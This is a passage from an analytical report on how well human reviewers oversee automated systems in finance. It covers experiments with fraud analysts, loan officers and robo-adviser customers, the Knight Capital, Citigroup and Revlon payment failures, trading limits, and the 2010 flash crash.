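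The score saved 28 seconds per order, mostly because analysts escalated fewer orders, which is perhaps not how a bank would hope to save time. Amarasinghe and colleagues added ten minutes for each escalated order, because a senior colleague would have to look into it. Escalations fell from 5.9% of orders to 2.2% once the analysts saw the score, which would account for about 22 of the 28 seconds (0.037 × 600 = 22).

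Analysts can get information that isn't on the screen by escalating an order to a senior colleague, who may do further research or ring the customer. So the score made the analysts less inclined to seek such information. This did no measurable harm here, perhaps because the score was reasonably good. Neither experiment tested what would happen if the score became unreliable, for instance after a faulty update.

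### What the explanations added

In the second experiment, none of the real explanations significantly improved the analysts' decisions, and some slowed the analysts down. The placebo explanations did about as well as the real ones. The analysts rated the information as much poorer when the reasons were random or irrelevant, but this didn't change the quality of their decisions, presumably because they were basing them on the order details and the score.

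A larger experiment might have found that explanations did harm. About 75 of the 500 orders in each condition were fraudulent. The analysts caught about 37 of them with the score alone, 29 or 30 with each of the real explanations, and only 22 with the irrelevant one. The researchers found no significant difference between the score alone and the real explanations, but with so few fraudulent orders, they could easily have missed one. The results are also harder to interpret because the analysts always began with the details, then got the score and then the explanations. By the end they may have been tired, or better at ignoring the explanations.

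The explanations did make the analysts more confident. They said they were sure of 12% of their decisions with the details alone, 24% with the score, and between 27% and 36% with a real explanation. They didn't escalate fewer orders, so the extra confidence doesn't seem to have changed what they did.

The first experiment also found that when SHAP and one of the other methods explained the same scores from the same system, only about three of their six facts matched on average. The third method named one particular fact in 90% of its explanations. A fraud reviewer who reads "new payee, unusual amount, unfamiliar device" might therefore have read a partly different list if the bank had chosen another method.

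After the second experiment, the analysts said the explanations had helped them find parts of the order to look at. They wanted the screen to bring the relevant details together so that they didn't have to scan the whole transaction. They also wanted to know how the highlighted facts compared with past decisions. Both requests relate to the keyhole effect, since they are more about finding and comparing information than about seeing how the model works.

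### Lending staff and a biased adviser

The largest of these experiments comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in Germany and Italy, half from banking and half from human resources. The bankers chose which of two people to lend to, and the recruiters chose which of two people to hire.

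In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, the applicants were real people who had taken part in an earlier stage. In the lending task, each applicant had received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and could choose how much to return. The professionals saw 12 pairs of applicants, with each person's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. The researchers paid each banker according to how much one of their chosen applicants had returned.

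Some of the professionals chose without help, some had advice from an AI system that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, and the rest had advice from a system that ignored both characteristics. The screen showed each applicant's overall grade, with plus and minus signs showing how each characteristic had affected it. The researchers told people which kind of system they had, and warned users of the biased one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

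Even when the system graded one applicant two steps above the other, people chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They followed the fair system no more often than the discriminatory one, and rated the two systems as equally fair despite the warning.

Following the AI's recommendations would have produced higher returns. Without AI, the applicants the bankers chose returned 109 units on average, no better than choosing at random. With AI, the bankers' choices returned 110 units for the discriminatory system and 107 for the fair one. The applicants those systems recommended returned 120 and 115, respectively. This comparison may overstate the AI's advantage, because the researchers didn't test their models on a separate group of applicants.

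Weak advice can still change who gets a loan. Suppose reviewers choose between a man and a woman for each of 1,000 loans, and a system that always recommends the man raises the men's chance of being chosen from 50% to 55%. Fifty more men and fifty fewer women would get loans. In the experiment, people working alone slightly favoured women. Those advised by the discriminatory system favoured men and also chose fewer Italians. The fair system removed the gender bias, but German participants still favoured Germans.

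Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people went along with the discriminatory system and also overrode the fair one to suit their own preferences. The second claim is stronger than the evidence for it. People who said they preferred a certain kind of applicant chose that kind more often, but to about the same degree whether they had the fair system, the discriminatory one or none. So the fair system neither stopped people from acting on their preferences nor prompted them to discriminate more. "Overrode" suggests that they studied its advice and rejected it, but they may have paid it little attention.

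Applying the result to a bank also requires care, because the main findings on discrimination combine the bankers with the recruiters. Bankers who worked without AI showed no bias by gender or nationality.

The EU Policy Lab (2025), the unit behind the study, takes it as a sign that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. That seems reasonable, at least for people who see one pair of applicants at a time and so can't see a pattern across thousands of choices. In later interviews, participants complained that they never found out whether they or the system had been right. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the system, and tended to put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair.

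### When a lender's judgement helps

Human judgement did better in Costello, Down and Mehta's (2020) *Machine plus man*, an experiment on trade credit, which businesses give when they let customers pay after delivery. The lenders used credit scores from an outside company's model. Costello and colleagues gave a randomly chosen half of the lenders a slider on the company's platform that let them move the score up or down.

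*Technology is changing lending* (Sutherland, 2021) reports that the slider led lenders to depart from the credit limits the model recommended, and that late payments then fell more and sales orders were bigger. The random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a comparison of lenders who like to adjust scores with lenders who don't. But the lenders could choose which customers to adjust, and probably chose the ones they knew something about, so the result doesn't suggest that a bank should make its officers adjust every score.

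*Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised experiment in car loans that had the opposite result. Loans approved by an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit than loans approved through the human process, and had 6.8% lower default rates. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans, but much worse on the risky and complex ones that a bank might be most tempted to send to a person.

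The two results are compatible because the car-loan experiment compared people with a machine, while the trade-credit experiment let people correct a machine's decisions. A lender could judge most customers less accurately than the model and still know that one of them has just won a large contract. In the car-loan experiment, the gap between people and the machine was also wider where the interests of the people approving loans were more likely to conflict with the lender's, which suggests that some of their poor decisions had little to do with how much they could see or understand.

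*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports field data from a Chinese lender to small businesses that fit this explanation. The lender used people alone until 2020, then AI alone, and from the middle of 2023 loan officers advised by an AI system. Officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they used more "soft" information, such as an impression of the owner that doesn't fit in a database. They added less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's. This wasn't an experiment, so the loans on which officers used soft information may have differed in other ways.

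A loan officer who learns about the electrician's broken wrist has soft information that the score doesn't include. An officer who has only the file the system used, but feels differently about it, is closer to the bankers in the European experiment, who would have done better to take the advice.

Encouragement may also help. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu, a researcher at Arizona State University, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question the AI's recommendations. This would be cheap for a bank to try, but it may work less well where officers already ignore most of the advice.

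### Investors who watch an algorithm

A robo-adviser invests customers' money by algorithm and periodically rebalances their portfolios, buying and selling to restore the intended mix of investments. In *Controllability in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2025) used 312 weeks of data from a South Korean robo-adviser to study what happened when customers had more control over rebalancing.

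When customers could approve the algorithm's rebalancing, their attention fell by about 34%, but their risk-adjusted returns rose by 4.4 percentage points. When they could also start a rebalancing themselves, attention rose by about 29% and returns fell by 3.9 points. According to Kim and colleagues, the customers who paid more attention made frequent manual changes, which worsened the algorithm's results.

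These customers were looking after their own savings and had no professional duty to supervise the algorithm. The algorithm also seems to have worked well throughout, so a customer could approve everything and still do well. The study doesn't show whether such a customer would notice a fault. But the fall in returns shows that a bank can't assume its overseers are doing better because they log in or intervene more often.

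A person's attention might matter more if they had fewer ways to act on it. For example, a risk manager watching a trading program may do less harm if he can only stop the program than if he can trade against it whenever he feels uneasy.

### What these studies leave untested

None of these studies looked at people who review money-laundering alerts. That work resembles fraud review but would be harder to test in the same way. The owner of a stolen card usually disputes the charge, so the retailer eventually learns which orders were fraudulent, and the researchers could check the analysts' answers. Laundered money often has no owner who will complain, so a bank may never learn whether its reviewer was wrong to close an alert. An experiment would probably need invented cases or old ones that investigators had already settled.

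*Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), a study of human reviewers in consumer lending, notes that people in the loop are poorly understood empirically, even though regulators increasingly rely on them. The table shows how far the main studies tested the three conditions that make up the keyhole account.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Partial view | Opaque system | Time pressure |
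|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jesus and colleagues | Order details, score and explanations | One order at a time; same details throughout | Varied | Timed, but no deadline varied |
| Amarasinghe and colleagues | The same, with placebo explanations | One order at a time; same details throughout | Varied | Timed, but no deadline varied |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | No AI, fair AI and discriminatory AI | Six facts per applicant throughout | AI's reasons on screen for everyone who had AI | Not varied |
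| Costello and colleagues | Lenders with and without a slider | Not varied | Not varied | Not varied |
| Kim and colleagues | Different kinds of customer control | Not varied | Not varied | Not varied |

No study in the table varied all three conditions. The two fraud experiments varied how much the analysts could learn about the system's reasons, and explanations made little difference to their decisions. No study varied how much of the case people could see or how much time they had. For those two conditions, the argument for a keyhole effect in finance rests on experiments in other fields and on calculations about queues and hidden errors.

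A bank could test all three in one experiment. It could give reviewers either the full file or a short summary, either a bare score or one they could recalculate with a fact removed, and either 30 seconds or as long as they liked. With 500 past orders for each of the eight combinations, the reviewers would judge 4,000 orders, compared with the 3,500 that the fraud analysts judged in the experiment by Amarasinghe and colleagues. At about a minute per order, three reviewers would need roughly 22 hours each.

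The bank would measure the effect of a deadline by comparing the 2,000 orders that had one with the 2,000 that didn't. At a fraud rate of 15%, each half would contain about 300 frauds, enough to detect a large difference in how many the reviewers caught. The bank would need more orders to find out whether a deadline hurts reviewers' performance more when they see only a summary, because each combination of deadline and view would have only about 150 frauds.

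## What supervisors could see when trading and payment systems failed

Official investigations offer another kind of evidence about narrow views and short deadlines in finance. Investigators can't change one condition and hold the others constant, as experimenters can, but they can often establish to the minute what was on a person's screen and what the person did next. Such records exist for three failures. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital flooded the American stock market with orders that nobody had asked for. In 2020 Citibank mistakenly sent almost $900 million to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. In 2022 a trader in another part of Citigroup meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion.

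### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The fullest account of its failure is *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued as part of a settlement. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight had a router called SMARS that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange was due to open a new programme for small investors on 1 August, and Knight had written code for the router so that its customers could take part. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg.

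Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on its servers. A counter stopped the function's small orders once they added up to what the customer wanted. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. In the days before the 2012 launch, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The setting would start the new function on seven servers, but on the eighth it would start Power Peg, which would keep sending orders after the customer's order was filled.

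The first signs came before the market opened. At about 8:01 an internal system began sending e-mails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight staff received 97 of them by 9:30. Knight hadn't designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When the market opened, the eighth server began to trade. Over about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in some companies and owed about $3.15 billion of shares in others. It eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions.

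Senior staff at Knight noticed something odd when the market opened. Their main risk-monitoring tool, PMON, listed the positions Knight had already built up. A large volume was accumulating in an account that held, among other things, trades Knight's systems couldn't match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but PMON didn't display it, so only someone who already knew the limit could tell that Knight had exceeded it. PMON also produced no alerts, and in heavy trading it fell behind and gave inaccurate figures. Because the account held positions from several sources, staff couldn't quickly work out where the new ones came from.

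The router went on trading while the technology team looked for the fault, which was on the one server that lacked the new code. In one attempt to fix it, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. This was a sensible guess, since the trouble had begun on the first morning that customers' orders used that code. But the removal caused further customer orders to start Power Peg on those seven servers too.

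The e-mails named the right function, but nobody used them to diagnose the fault after the market opened either. The SEC doesn't explain in its order what finally stopped the trading.

A wider view would have been most useful before 9:30. Someone who read the first e-mails had almost an hour and a half to find out why a function Knight had abandoned nine years earlier was producing errors. The SEC thinks including these messages in Knight's monitoring could have prevented the event.

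After the open, a better display would have helped less. If the unwanted positions had grown steadily to their final total of $6.65 billion and all gone through the one account, they would have passed the $2 million limit within a second and reached about $150 million after a minute. A screen showing the position next to the limit would have made the scale of the problem obvious, but someone would still have had to decide to disconnect the router. Staff could have done that without knowing the cause. However, Knight had given them no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, and disconnecting this one would have interrupted service to real customers, which may be why they tried to repair it first.

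If they had disconnected it after two minutes, Knight would have lost about $20 million at the average rate. An automatic stop at the $2 million limit would have acted in about a second. The average is a crude guide, because the final loss also depended on what Knight got for the shares afterwards, but a better display and a quick decision could probably have saved most of the money.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

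Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined Citigroup's London trading firm a total of £61.6 million in May 2024 for weaknesses in its trading controls. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) reconstruct the worst incident step by step.

On a British bank holiday, after a large client request involving futures on a worldwide share index, a trader set out to sell a basket of European shares to offset part of the firm's risk. One of the tools for building such a basket wasn't working, so the trader entered the order directly into the firm's order system. The system had one box for the basket's value in dollars and another for the number of units of the index. The trader typed 58 million into the units box. At roughly $7,700 a unit, this created orders in 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

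The trader checked the order's size in a field next to the quantity. This field normally showed the basket's value, which the system calculated by multiplying the number of units by the index price. The price feed was down, so the system multiplied by −1 instead and the field showed −58,000,000. That looked right to a trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares. Other fields on the screen showed the correct value, but the trader looked only at this one. A blank field would have been safer, because the trader would have had to find the value elsewhere.

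At 08:56 a box appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible. According to the PRA, 65 came from hard blocks, which the trader couldn't override, and the other 646 came from soft blocks, which the trader could dismiss all at once. Reading the whole list would have meant going through 40 screens, which would take about an hour at five seconds a warning. The trader could press "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings" without scrolling, and pressed the second.

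This was almost a literal keyhole, but a taller window would have added little. The only warning about the basket as a whole was at the bottom of the 711 lines, and it gave no total value because it depended on the same missing price. It read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found", where "wave notional" means the total value of the basket.

The visible lines may have contained enough to reveal the mistake. Divided equally among 349 stocks, $58 million is about $166,000 per order. Even one warning that an order had exceeded the $50 million soft limit for a single order would have been very hard to reconcile with the intended trade. Most of the soft warnings concerned either this limit or orders that were large compared with normal trading in the stock, so some of the 18 visible lines probably did too.

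The trader may have had little reason to expect anything useful from the box. In November 2020, a trader on the same desk closed a similar warning before an order went wrong for a different reason. That trader later explained that traders often saw the box because of problems with market data and price limits. On a holiday morning with a price feed down, a list of warnings could easily have looked routine.

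The trader then had to give final confirmation in a second box. This short box correctly showed 291 orders with a total value of about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount. The trader clicked "OK". A narrow view can't explain this click, because the total was on the screen. The trader had already checked the value once and found the expected number, and may have seen no need to check again.

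According to the FCA's figures, automatic controls stopped most of the basket. The figures don't add up exactly because of rounding and the sales that went through.

| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created the basket | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard blocks in the order system stopped some orders | 58 | $248bn |
| The trading system rejected others on arrival | 7 | $7bn |
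| Controls suspended others after they began to trade | 242 | $163bn |
| The rest could still trade until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6bn |

The trading algorithm also limited the damage because it was designed to spread its sales over the rest of the day. But within five minutes of the first sales, a broad index of European shares outside Britain was just over 4% below its previous close.

At 09:07 the trader opened a different system to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. It should have shown a $1.075 billion position that would gain if prices rose. Instead it showed a quickly growing $800 million position, mostly in European shares, that would gain if prices fell. The trader returned to the order system, found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 09:10:30. By then the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 24 times the intended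 amount, and the mistake cost it $48 million.

So a wider view helped to end the incident, though partly by luck, because the trader had opened the second system for another reason. The second system was a better check than the value field because it showed how the trades affected the firm's position. The value field had only repeated the number the trader typed, with a minus sign.

### The people who watched from other screens

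Besides the trader, a desk that usually looked after clients' orders was overseeing the firm's own algorithmic orders that morning. It had taken over at 08:48 from the team that normally watched them for problems, whose staff were on planned leave. Within seconds of the first sales, the monitoring system showed 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Staff could see there that all the alerts came from a single trader, but nobody on the covering desk passed them on.

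The covering desk was busy with clients asking why the market was falling. Its staff called other trading desks and searched the newswires for the cause, although the explanation was in a system they were responsible for watching. They learned of their firm's part in the fall only after the trader had cancelled the order. They needed something to connect the alerts with the fall they were trying to explain, and more data would hardly have helped.

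Another team did have a narrow view, because its software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team e-mailed the covering desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order, got no reply, and followed up four hours later. Such a filter keeps a list short enough to read, but here it also removed the best evidence of how serious the problem was. A single line reading "234 suspensions, one trader" would have kept the list just as short without losing that evidence.

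A year earlier, in May 2021, the firm's monitors had received no warning when its system sent an exchange about 600 orders a second, more than a million in total, before staff stopped it. A software bug had switched off the control that should have caught duplicate orders, so the control produced no alerts. The bug had gone unnoticed for four months, and according to the PRA, the exchange rather than the firm spotted the flood of orders. Staff who take a lack of alerts to mean that all is well can't tell a healthy system from one whose alerts have failed.

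### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders, August 2020

Human overseers were part of the payment process in the Revlon case. Citibank handled payments on a loan to Revlon, and on 11 August 2020 it was supposed to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest and move about $894 million of principal, the amount Revlon had borrowed, to an internal account while it processed a restructuring of the loan. According to the website BTW Media, the bank instead sent $893,944,008.52 of principal to 315 lenders' accounts, along with the interest.

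The bank's payment software, Flexcube, sent every payment out of the bank by default because most of the bank's transfers went to outsiders, according to *When Six Eyes Just Aren’t Enough*, an article by the American law firm Cadwalader. Staff had to fill in three fields to override this and keep the principal inside the bank. They filled in only the one labelled "principal" and assumed that this was enough.

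Citibank required three people to handle such a payment. Another law firm's summary, Armstrong Teasdale's *Multimillion-Dollar Mistake*, describes how a "maker" entered the payment, a "checker" reviewed it and an "approver" gave it a final review. If three reviewers each catch 90% of errors independently, only one error in 1,000 gets past all of them. But these three all had the same mistaken idea of what the fields did, so the second and third reviews were no better than the first at catching this kind of error.

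The screen didn't show the staff their mistake. BTW Media reports that the final warning showed neither the total amount nor that the principal would leave the bank. The staff could see which boxes contained entries, but they had to work out from memory what those entries would do. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they had the power to stop the payment but did not know enough about what each choice would lead to.

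Time pressure like Knight's doesn't explain the error, because no payments were leaving the bank while the three people decided. They couldn't cancel the payment once they had approved it, so when the bank discovered the mistake the next day, it had to ask for its money back. Lenders returned about $385 million, according to the law firm Choate (2022), but a group of fund managers refused to return over $500 million.

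After a six-day trial, a federal court in New York decided in February 2021 that the lenders could keep the money. The court relied on a rule that can let a creditor keep a mistaken payment if it was owed the money and had no notice of the mistake. The Second Circuit appeals court reversed the decision in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022). One of its two reasons, according to Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022), was that the lenders had ignored "red flags". Revlon's debt was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar because so many people thought the company was insolvent, so a sudden repayment in full should have made the lenders suspicious. Citibank settled with the ten remaining lenders in December 2022, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*.

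The reversal concerned the lenders' right to the money, so it doesn't change the account of how Citibank's staff came to approve the payment. The lenders also had only a partial view. Each received an amount that matched its share of the loan to the penny, but none could see what Citibank's staff had intended. The two courts disagreed about how much the lenders should have inferred from what they knew.

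A message saying "This will send $894 million out of the bank to 315 accounts" might have been enough for Citibank's staff to catch the error. All three could have compared that figure with the $7.8 million they meant to send, even if they still misunderstood the fields. Showing a correct total doesn't always prevent a mistake, since the Citigroup trader clicked on a $196 billion confirmation. But it would have had a better chance of working at Citibank, because three people would have had to overlook the same figure.

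Errors the size of the Revlon payment are rare, but Dickinson Law reports that five mistaken transfers, each of hundreds of millions of dollars, had become public since 2014. The reviewers in those cases may have made quite different mistakes.

### Faulty deployment and missing limits

Supervisors' narrow view is only one possible explanation of these failures. There are several others for Knight, and the simplest is that a technician missed a server during the installation. The SEC thinks a written rule requiring a second person to check the installation could have prevented the failure. Such a check takes minutes and doesn't require anyone to understand 4 million trades.

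Baxter and Cartlidge (2013), in *Flying by the seat of their pants*, also blamed a faulty deployment, but described a different error. Writing before the SEC published its findings, they thought Knight had probably released its test software onto the live exchange, where it bought and sold shares at a loss. They drew on an outside company's analysis of the public trading record and acknowledged that the cause was still in doubt. They put the loss at $440 million.

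According to one outside account, Knight's traders had no idea that anything was wrong, because the test software didn't report profits or losses. But the SEC found that senior staff noticed the growing positions when the market opened. Outsiders could see from the trading record what Knight had bought and sold, but not what was on PMON, Knight's position-monitoring tool. The mistake is a reason to be wary of confident explanations of what overseers knew, especially from people who never saw the overseers' screens.

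Baxter and Cartlidge also make an argument that applies whatever the cause. They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's paper from the early 1980s, *Ironies of Automation*, whose central irony is that more advanced control systems seem to make the human operator's contribution more important. Firms leave people to monitor the automation and expect them to step in when it fails, but don't give them the resources to do so. In a chemical plant, the laws of physics and chemistry limit how quickly some processes can run. A trading system has no comparable limit, so its supervisors have less time to catch up with it.

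They also describe an experiment with a small artificial market in which people traded alongside simple programs. A bug made the programs trade at prices far from sensible levels, and the researchers found it only through extensive analysis after the market had run. This is a single anecdote, but it counts against the idea that a full view is enough, since the market was much simpler than a real one and the researchers had built the experiment themselves.

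Missing limits better explain why the losses became so large. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the value of a whole basket since May 2013, and by 2022 the limit was $4 billion. The London desk had no such block, and the FCA concluded that one would have prevented the incident. At Knight, certain strategies in one trading group shut down automatically when they passed a limit on profit and loss. Both firms knew how to build the kind of protection they needed but hadn't installed it where the error occurred.

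Limits also have gaps. A block on orders above $4 billion would have let through a mistaken order for $3.9 billion, 67 times what the trader wanted to sell. Limits can also become outdated. One Citigroup control suspended trading in a stock when its price had moved too far from its level at the start of the order. Staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic was making prices volatile, and nobody reviewed it until after the incident two years later. The 5% threshold would have suspended more of the orders.

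A limit would also have been harder to set for Citibank. A bank that regularly makes large payments can't refuse every transfer above a modest amount, and the size of this one was suspicious only to someone who knew that most of the money was supposed to stay in the bank. A more useful control might have required staff to enter the amount they expected to leave the bank, so that the software could refuse a payment that didn't match. That would still have depended on the staff knowing how much they meant to send, which they did.

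### Whether the organisation was to blame

*Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) uses 189 interviews with people in the markets and fieldwork at a trading firm to compare two older theories of accidents. One is the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow argued that some technology will have serious accidents whatever its operators do, because its parts interact in ways that people can't foresee or quickly understand, and are so tightly coupled that a fault in one spreads before anyone can intervene.

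Knight fits this description fairly well, because the reused setting, the relocated counter and the neglected server were each harmless until all three came together. Perrow also warned that extra safety features may complicate a system and so create new ways for it to fail. Citigroup's 2021 bug, for example, came from an attempt to switch off a check that another system already performed. The change accidentally disabled other checks that the firm still needed.

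The rival theory comes from studies of "high-reliability organisations", such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which do dangerous work for long periods with few accidents. Researchers in this tradition credit good management. People in these organisations look for small failures and report them, resist easy explanations and let whoever knows most take charge in a crisis. On this theory, Knight's disaster was avoidable. In October 2011 one of its desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem without asking whether its systems could send faulty orders for some other reason.

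The PRA gives even stronger evidence of this kind against Citigroup. In August 2020, 21 months before the incident, the firm's own auditors found that nobody was monitoring traders' overrides of soft blocks in several systems, including the one the trader later used. They warned that erroneous orders might go through and disrupt the market. The PRA had also repeatedly criticised the firm's controls. The FCA adds that the team responsible for watching the firm's own orders had been one person short for a year, although the firm had tried to fill the post.

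An auditor with a wider view than the trader's had warned the firm about the weakness in writing, but the firm didn't put the right control in place in time. The keyhole effect can't explain that failure, though it does help explain why the remaining protection, a person with a list of warnings, was weaker than managers might have assumed.

Min and Borch think trading firms should adopt practices from high-reliability organisations, partly to avoid another failure like Knight's. But they criticise both theories for treating an organisation or system as if it were cut off from its surroundings. Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume in 37 stocks whose prices moved by more than 10%, so other firms were reacting to prices that Knight's fault had distorted. At Citigroup, the covering desk treated the market's fall as an outside event, although its own firm was selling into it.

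Careful behaviour by each firm can make a market less stable, according to Min and Borch. For instance, if many firms see strange prices and stop trading as a precaution, the remaining sellers may have nobody to sell to. No firm could judge this risk from its own screens, however good they were, because it depends on what other firms are about to do.

### Judging the overseers fairly

The warning signs in these accounts look more obvious in hindsight than they would have at the time. The SEC picked out the 97 e-mails after it knew which server had failed. Knight's staff would have had to pick them out from everything else that arrived that morning, without knowing that there was anything to find. Removing the new code also looks foolish only to someone who knows that the missing code was the problem.

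The regulators were deciding whether the firms had broken rules that require adequate controls, so they described the controls that were missing. After an accident, investigators can usually name several measures that would each have prevented it. At Knight, a second check of the servers, someone to read the e-mails or a limit on the router might each have prevented the disaster or kept it small. This makes it hard to identify any one missing control as the cause, and it doesn't show which control would be most useful against the next fault.

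Knowing the outcome also distorts judgements about someone's decision to dismiss a warning. Suppose the traders on a desk see the warning box ten times a day, or 2,500 times a year, and it signals a disaster like Citigroup's once in ten years. Dismissing it would be harmless in 24,999 cases out of 25,000, so no trader would learn from experience to take it seriously.

Skipping the check could still be a bad habit for the firm. A $48 million loss spread over 25,000 boxes is $1,920 for each one, which would pay for much more than five minutes of a trader's time. The comparison would change if checking delayed urgent trades or often failed to reveal the error. A trader can't make this calculation from a few years at a desk, but the firm could keep a record of every override and its outcome. Citigroup's auditors had found in 2020 that nobody was monitoring the overrides, so it is hard to tell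 whether the trader's first click was unusually careless or routine on the desk.

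## Automatic limits and the rules for human supervisors in finance

An automatic limit, such as the ones Knight and Citigroup were missing, stops an order that breaks a preset rule, so nobody has to notice the problem first. People still have to decide what the limit measures, how strict it is and who takes over when it stops an order.

### How the limits work

Suppose a trading program tries to buy 20,000 shares at £10.20 each, when the last trade was at £10. Before the order leaves the firm, software checks it against several limits. The first might reject any price more than 5% away from the last trade. This price is 2% away, so the order passes. The second might reject any order worth more than £1 million, and this one is worth £204,000. The third adds the order to the shares the firm already owns. If the firm limits its holding to £5 million and already has £4.9 million, the order would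 take the holding over the limit, so the software rejects the order.

A firm can make each of these a soft block or a hard block. A soft block lets an unusual but sensible order through quickly, as long as someone reads the warning. With a hard block, the trader has to ask someone to change the limit, which takes time. Firms may therefore set their hard blocks so high that they stop only enormous mistakes.

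The third limit matters because a faulty program can do a lot of damage with small orders. If it sends 50 orders a second, each worth £10,000, every order is far below the £1 million limit, but together they reach £5 million in ten seconds.

A kill switch stops a program that is already trading by blocking new orders and cancelling any that are still waiting at the exchange. A person can press it, or software can trigger it when losses pass a certain amount. It can't reverse completed trades, so someone has to deal with whatever the firm now owns. If the program had bought £3 million of shares and was about to sell futures to protect the firm against a fall in the market, stopping it then would leave the firm exposed. This risk gives staff some reason to hesitate, so a firm should decide in advance who can press the switch and when.

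Exchanges also set limits that apply to everyone trading there. A market halt stops all trading in a share or future for a few seconds or minutes. A price band lets trading continue but blocks trades outside a certain price range.

Every limit has a keyhole of its own, because it reacts only to what it measures.

| Limit | What it measures | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Price limit | Distance from the last price | A normal price for far too many shares |
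| Size limit | Value of a single order | Thousands of small orders |
| Position limit | Shares bought minus shares sold | Repeated buying and selling at a loss |
| Loss limit | Money lost at current prices | A bad position whose price hasn't moved yet |
| Market halt | A large price change in a short time | A slower fall |

Suppose a faulty program buys 1,000 shares at £10.01, sells them at £9.99 and repeats this 50 times a second. It loses £1,000 a second, or £60,000 a minute, but its position keeps returning to zero. The price, size and position limits would all allow this. A loss limit would stop it if the software had correct prices. A missing price had already undermined one of the checks on the Citigroup trader's screen.

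Banks could use similar limits outside trading. A bank could pause its fraud system if the system stopped fifty similar payments in a morning, or its credit model if refusals jumped from 20% to 30% of applications in a day. Either limit might catch a faulty update, but it wouldn't help the electrician with the broken wrist, because a single mistaken refusal barely changes the total.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

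American share and futures prices fell sharply within minutes on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, then rebounded. Staff of the SEC and the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reported their investigation of the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The commissions themselves took no position on the findings.

A fund manager had started a program to sell E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If 100,000 contracts traded in one minute, it would try to sell 9,000 in the next.

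High volume usually means a large seller can find buyers. Here, much of the buying came from high-frequency traders, whose programs hold positions only briefly. They absorbed the sales for about nine minutes, then sold heavily for the next three. This raised the volume, so the fund manager's program sold faster. The high-frequency traders then passed contracts back and forth among themselves, which added volume but no buyers who meant to keep the contracts.

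Such a program could sustain its own selling. If each contract it sold changed hands about 11 times within the minute, those trades alone would be enough for it to sell the same number again in the next minute (11 × 0.09 ≈ 1). The real market was more complicated because other people were trading too. The fund manager's program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. That was less than half of the roughly 80,000 contracts that all longer-term sellers sold, while longer-term buyers bought only about 50,000.

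At 2:45:28, an automatic control at CME, the exchange where the futures traded, paused trading in them for five seconds. CME had designed the control to interrupt a chain reaction among stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls to a chosen level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. FIA's *Special report CFTC and SEC hold first meeting joint advisory committee* explains that new orders can arrive during the pause, and the exchange can match them with the waiting stop-loss orders.

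CME Group (2010) said the pause let traders enter, change or cancel orders, and that this led to the recovery. CME had an interest in praising its own control, but slides from the SEC (2010) also date the start of the rebound to the pause. One crash can't establish how far prices would have fallen without the pause.

The five-second pause gave people who already wanted to buy enough time to place an order, but hardly enough time for anyone to work out why prices were falling. Many of the orders that arrived during the pause probably came from programs. A longer pause would give people more time to think, but it would also keep them from trading. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a committee advising the two regulators thought the pause had worked well but might be too short if major news was moving the market.

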